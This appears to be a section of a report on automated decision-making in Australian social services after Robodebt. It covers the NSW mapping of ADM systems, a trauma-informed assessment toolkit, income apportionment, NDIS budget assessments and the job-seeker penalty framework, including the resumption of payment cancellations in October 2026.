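The technology industry's main concern is that regulation should not deprive the public of the benefits of automation. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) emphasises the potential for greater efficiency and accuracy in its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025). In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), the current Commonwealth Ombudsman, Anderson, also thinks that well-designed systems can improve services. Carney does not dispute this, and writes in *The Automated Welfare State* that Centrelink's early computer systems saved a good deal of work and prevented some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff.

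AIIA described the consultation as a critical chance to act on the Royal Commission's two recommendations. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cost. Carney accepts that building transparent software inside government may be more expensive than buying it. He thinks the government should pay the difference, because otherwise welfare recipients give up their right to an explanation to save the government money.

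It is also reasonable to take time over a general law. It would have to work for customs and commerce as well as benefits, and Carney allows that the rules outside welfare may need more nuance. His difficulty in defining a "decision" shows how easily a hurried law could cover too much or too little. But this does not explain why simple duties should wait. In October 2024, more than a year after the Royal Commission reported, Weatherall and colleagues wrote that Services Australia was still issuing debt notices that did not explain how it had calculated the debt. Carney attributes the delay to the government's decisions after the May 2025 election to make productivity a priority and drop its plan for separate AI legislation. He adds that work on the framework was reportedly stuck in committees that disagreed about monitoring and enforcement.

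Carney's deepest doubt is whether his own field, law, could stop a future scheme with all of Robodebt's features except the illegality. Courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, so a lawful scheme that was inaccurate or cruel might last much longer. Exposing its harms might not end it either. After adverse findings about how Universal Credit treated people with irregular pay, the British government declined to rebuild the benefit system, saying this would cost too much.

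Carney draws on the political scientist Jacob Priergaard, who attributes Robodebt to the budget process, the compliance system and the split between the department that sets welfare policy and the one that delivers it. The delivery department cannot change who qualifies for a benefit, so when the government demands savings, the department can only cut the cost of its services or pursue recipients harder. Robodebt did both. A better right of appeal would not relieve the pressure to find savings.

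Governments keep large savings measures secret until the budget, so Carney thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to design such schemes openly with recipients beforehand. He suggests instead starting each one as a trial that can change in response to what users report. The Department of Finance would then have to accept that the promised savings might shrink, which he expects to be as politically difficult as it was under Robodebt.

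Carney concludes that welfare automation needs a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. This is more convincing than relying on appeals, because few people appealed. But the Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt, and the Royal Commission found that the office did not use them and left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Carney attributes this to a culture of "keeping in with government". A new regulator would need enough independence to resist that culture, but it would be set up by the government whose savings it might block.

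## What has ADM+S found and built in social services beyond Robodebt?

The regulator that Carney wants would first need to know which automated systems exist. Agencies in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, had no specific duty to disclose theirs. The state's Ombudsman, who oversees the conduct of public bodies, therefore funded ADM+S researchers to find out which systems existed. The centre has also built a toolkit for service providers and started work on a tool for welfare lawyers. Carney has compared Robodebt with three other disputed federal systems.

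### Mapping automated systems in New South Wales

The Ombudsman had already found a serious case at Revenue NSW, which collects the state's taxes and fines. The agency used an automated system to issue garnishee orders, which take money directly from a debtor's bank account. Orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, causing hardship to welfare recipients and others on low incomes. In 2021 the Ombudsman published legal advice that the system had operated unlawfully for about three years, because no authorised person had done the reasoning required to issue an order.

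In *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) defined an ADM system as a fully or partly automated technical system that a state body or council uses in administrative decisions affecting people. The system might make the final decision, recommend one, guide an official through the steps or gather some of the facts. It did not have to involve AI. The researchers left out clinical decisions, purely internal business processes and the simplest forms of automation.

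In 2023, ADM+S researchers surveyed state bodies and every local council about the automated systems they were using, had recently discontinued or planned to introduce within three years. Responding was voluntary.

| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 206 | 128 |
| Replied | 77 (37%) | 35 (27%) |
| Had or planned at least one system | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |
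| In use | 89 | 53 |
| In a pilot, in development or planned | 45 | 23 |

State bodies named the technology behind 99 of their systems. Of these, 45 used a structured decision-making tool, which takes an official through set questions or steps, and 24 used fully automated rules. Councils used full automation more than any other type, often for simple, repetitive tasks.

Weatherall and colleagues also received 26 responses to a more detailed survey about particular systems. Almost all of these systems had input from technical staff, policy staff and users during design, but fewer than half had input from lawyers. The sample is small, but the result is worrying after Robodebt, where officials disregarded a warning from lawyers. Many of the agencies in this survey may never have asked for legal advice at all.

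### Child protection, housing and rebates

The Communities and Justice portfolio, which includes child protection, social housing, courts and prisons, reported 29 systems, more than any other portfolio except transport. The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) briefly describes them in the agencies' own words. ChildStory helps staff make structured decisions when they answer the child protection helpline or assess families in the field. Connect for Safety uses approximate matching to find records that may be relevant to a child protection case. Another system automates work at the housing contact centre.

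The department was also exploring a tool to identify risk automatically. This appears to be the project Weatherall and colleagues describe as predicting whether a child's placement in out-of-home care will be stable.

These descriptions do not show how well the tools work, and there is reason for caution about those used in child protection. Weatherall and colleagues cite a 2019 independent review, commissioned by the state government, of Aboriginal children in out-of-home care. It found that safety and risk assessment tools could reinforce prejudice against Aboriginal families when inexperienced or biased caseworkers filled them in. Keeping a human in the process had therefore not been enough to make it fair. Official guidance also stressed consultation with Aboriginal people, but little took place.

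ADM+S acknowledges a case for automation, noting that influential advocates, including the OECD, expect it to make social services more efficient, reduce human error and bias, and tailor support to each person. Weatherall and colleagues accept that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent, which helps people if the decisions are accurate.

The state's energy department, for example, checks some rebate applicants' concession cards against Centrelink's records, and another system uses the results to decide automatically who qualifies for a bill relief payment. This could spare people from proving their low income again. A mistake might deny someone help they need, but it would not give them a debt.

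Online birth registration shows both a benefit and a risk of automation. Parents liked the convenience, so demand outpaced the pilot. But the system then let a journalist register a baby as "Methamphetamine Rules", although the law prohibits offensive names. The registry turned off automatic registration while it added a check on names, according to the Ombudsman's list.

### What the survey missed

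Most state bodies and councils did not reply, and the survey missed important systems. The Ombudsman's list marks Revenue NSW's main systems for fines and debts as reported after the survey closed. The researchers' figures therefore leave out the agency whose unlawful garnishee orders had helped prompt concern about automation.

The NSW Police Force reported having no ADM systems within the project's scope. Yet Weatherall and colleagues describe a police intelligence system, Chimera, that automatically produced a shortlist of people for closer police attention. The police stopped using the targeting plan for young people in 2023 but could still use it for adults. The police may not have considered a shortlist a decision, but the researchers' definition included systems that only contribute to decisions.

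Other officials also resisted the label "ADM". Some preferred to call their software a "workflow" or "digital" system, and some thought ADM meant replacing the human decision-maker altogether. Agencies also counted systems differently. A large agency might report a database with many automated functions as one system, while a small council listed each function separately. The researchers therefore call their work a mapping and warn against treating it as a count.

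To check what the public could see, the researchers searched official websites, annual reports and purchasing records. They found 150 possible systems across 67 councils, whereas 14 councils had reported 77 systems. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a website may describe a project that never started or has ended. The International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* says the published list reached 275 systems after the Ombudsman asked state agencies to check and add to their entries. Some agencies' details were withheld for security or confidentiality.

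Weatherall and colleagues concluded that voluntary disclosure would not be enough, and the Ombudsman agreed in comments reported by FST. A compulsory public register would help, but it would have to define a system by its role and its effect on people. Otherwise an agency could avoid registration by calling its software something else.

### The trauma-informed toolkit

The *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* (Henman, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help service providers assess whether a system will distress the people who use it. It applies an established idea from social work to algorithms: a trauma-informed service is designed so that it does not cause trauma or revive past trauma.

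The toolkit helps an organisation think through how an automated system might do either, and how to make the system safer. Staff can use it at any stage, from the first idea to the evaluation of a working system. It is mainly for social services, though Henman and colleagues think any organisation using automation could benefit.

A useful question for such an assessment is whether people can opt out. Suppose a homelessness service plans an online form that ranks applicants for emergency housing. A woman leaving a violent partner has to describe the violence, and the system gives her a low priority without explanation. This might bring back the experience of not being believed.

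The service could let applicants speak to a caseworker instead, but would need to check that this was a real alternative. If an applicant loses her place in the queue by asking for a caseworker, she may feel she has to use the form. If the caseworker cannot see what she has already written, she has to tell her story again. The caseworker also needs the authority to change the ranking, unlike Centrelink staff under Robodebt, who had orders not to intervene. People who have been homeless could help with the design and identify such problems before the service buys any software.

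ADM+S's project summary calls it an "audit framework", while Henman and colleagues describe the finished toolkit as a way to help organisations reflect on themselves. A self-reflection tool is probably easier for a small charity to use than a formal audit, but it depends on managers who want to find problems, and Robodebt's managers continued the scheme despite plenty of evidence of harm.

Henman and colleagues say the toolkit was co-designed and piloted, but their description includes no evidence that it reduces harm. A pilot can show that staff understand the questions and find them useful. To show that the toolkit benefits clients, researchers would need to compare clients' experiences before and after a service used it, or compare similar services with and without it.

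### A tool for reading Centrelink's records

When a client disputes a debt, welfare rights lawyers can request the client's records under freedom of information law, but much of what Centrelink releases is output from its computer systems. ADM+S has a project to design, prototype and pilot a tool that automatically extracts data from these documents.

Such records are hard to use partly because a computer system produces them to administer payments rather than to help outsiders check debts. To check a debt, a lawyer has to establish what the client earned each fortnight, what income Centrelink used and what it paid. A year has 26 fortnights, and later corrections may change the figures for any of them.

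A tool that arranged the figures by fortnight could make some errors easy to see. For example, if a client with casual work appeared to earn the same amount every fortnight, that would suggest their income had been averaged. Lawyers would still have to check important figures against the original documents, because an extraction error could hide a mistake or make a correct figure look wrong. ADM+S describes the project's aims but gives no results, so there is not yet evidence that the tool is accurate or saves lawyers time.

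### Income apportionment

In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, a lecture published in the *Sydney Law Review*, Carney (2026) compares Robodebt with disputes over income apportionment, disability support budgets and penalties for job seekers. Of these, income apportionment uses arithmetic most like Robodebt's.

This is the error mentioned earlier, which arose when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. The law required Centrelink to count earnings in the period when the person first "earned, derived or received" them. Most payslips did not show which days the person had worked, so from 2004 to 2020 Centrelink assumed which dates the earnings belonged to.

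This could go wrong under the invented benefit rules from the averaging example (A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200). Suppose a payslip for A$800 overlaps equally with two benefit fortnights, but the person did all the work in the first and had no other income. The correct benefit is A$300 for the first fortnight and A$600 for the second, or A$900 in total. If Centrelink splits the earnings equally, it pays A$500 each fortnight, and the person receives A$100 too much through no fault of their own. With a different pattern of work, the same assumption could leave someone underpaid.

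As with Robodebt, Centrelink used an assumption about timing where the law required evidence, and chose not to obtain that evidence routinely from employers. But unlike Robodebt, apportionment was not a scheme to find debts. Carney describes the apportionment error as unintentional and undetected, and the fortnightly errors were small.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal found the practice unlawful in 2024. On appeal in 2025, the Full Federal Court agreed, for different reasons, but held that a 2020 change to the law had incidentally made the practice valid from then on. The High Court gave permission for a further appeal that November.

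The government decided not to recalculate everyone's payments, mainly because the necessary daily records were missing. Instead, a 2025 Act retrospectively made the old practice lawful and set up a scheme paying those affected up to A$600 each. The total cost was A$286 million. The Act expressly excluded Robodebt victims from the retrospective change, so it did not legalise their debts.

The department had also considered cancelling all the apportionment debts, but rejected this as unfair to people with other kinds of debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this a very weak reason, since the government had caused the overpayments, and Carney agrees. A flat payment may be a reasonable response to missing records, but pursuing a debt that the government may be unable to calculate correctly is harder to justify.

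### Disability support budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme gives disabled people individual budgets for the support they need. It originally aimed to tailor each budget to the person, but this required participants to collect medical and other reports. People with money or useful contacts could make a stronger case. Costs also grew faster than expected, which made standard assessments attractive to the government.

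An earlier government abandoned a plan to have independent assessors use tools that Carney considers unsuitable. In September 2025 the agency that runs the scheme chose a new assessment instrument, I-CAN version 6, built by Melbourne University. An accredited professional uses it in an interview to help determine the participant's budget, without relying on specialist reports that the participant supplies. The agency planned to begin trials in mid-2026. It had also tested Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, for drafting budgets for human planners to consider.

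The new instrument resembles Robodebt in the pressure to control costs and the risk that a standard calculation will miss a person's circumstances. Otherwise the cases are quite different. The new instrument sets future support and does not demand money back, a professional conducts the interview, and treating people with similar needs alike is arguably fairer.

If someone disagrees with the result, Carney expects a tribunal to be able to do little more than run the scoring again. The person could show that the assessor had applied the tool incorrectly, but might not be able to argue that the tool left out something important. Carney points to a precedent from the 1990s, when a points score replaced individual judgement in disability pension claims. People could still appeal after that change, but mainly to have the score rechecked.

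### Penalties for job seekers

Unemployed people on benefits usually have to attend appointments, apply for jobs or take part in other activities. Private companies under government contract run most of the services that manage these requirements. The Targeted Compliance Framework is the system of penalties for people who do not meet the requirements.

In principle, when a person misses a requirement, the framework first suspends their payment, then restores it with back pay once they comply. Repeated or serious breaches can lead to the loss of half the payment and then all of it. A smartphone app shows each person's demerit points and whether they are in the green, orange or red zone. Carney considers the policy sensible because it is meant to warn people before penalising them, but he calls its administration incompetent.

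In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the framework was operating contrary to law. Parliament had changed one penalty from an automatic consequence into a decision that required someone to consider all the person's circumstances, but the department had not changed the software. The department had also failed for three years to introduce digital protections that the law required. Deloitte, which the department hired to review the framework, could not give assurance that any part of it complied with the law.

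The system also miscounted the 28 days that people have to reconnect with their employment service before their payment can be cancelled. By law, the period starts when the person is first notified, but the system started it at the missed contact. If someone missed an appointment on 1 March and received notice on 8 March, the period would end on 29 March in the system but on 5 April under the law. Carney cites an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres that specialise in social security, that this put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments.

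In one quarter, 194,670 of the 641,135 people with compulsory requirements, about 30 per cent, had their payments suspended. Even a short suspension can leave a person on a very low income unable to buy food or pay rent, and later back pay does not reverse an eviction.

This closely resembles Robodebt. Software acted against large numbers of people without following the law, and many had to deal with it only online. But parliament had authorised penalties of this kind, which it never did for averaged debts. Private employment companies also supplied much of the information. The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, found that their records were often minimal and generic. New information accounted for 61 per cent of the overturned decisions, which suggests that many errors began before the software imposed a penalty.

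Carney argues that the government cannot simply switch the framework off, because it has long contracts with the companies and both main parties support compulsory activities. He expects repairs to take two years or more. He may be right about the framework as a whole, but the government had already paused the most severe penalties without ending the contracts.

### The return of cancellations in October 2026

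That pause ended on 26 October 2026. The department can again cancel payments when people do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The department has also resumed suspending payments when people refuse suitable work or do not start a job they have accepted.

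The department argues that it has dealt with the causes of the earlier failures. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, quotes it as saying that "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training" are being put in place. Correct programming could fix the 28-day count, and training could improve the information that employment companies provide.

Critics say the department has not shown that the changes work. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) contains a joint statement by five organisations, including the Australian Council of Social Service and Economic Justice Australia. All five belong to the department's own reference group on the framework, and they say their questions remain unanswered. They also report that callers to the national helpline routinely wait more than three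 hours for help with unfair penalties. These waits matter because people have four weeks to prevent a cancellation.

The number of people affected could be large. According to the joint statement, the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. Carney reports only about 50 permanent losses of payment a quarter, a figure that must cover a narrower category or a later period.

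The two sides also differ over human judgement. The Antipoverty Centre says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that the restored powers allow cancellation without human oversight. If so, better software would not address the Ombudsman's finding that the law required someone to consider each person's circumstances. The group also says the responsible minister, Amanda Rishworth, refused to say she was confident the system was lawful.
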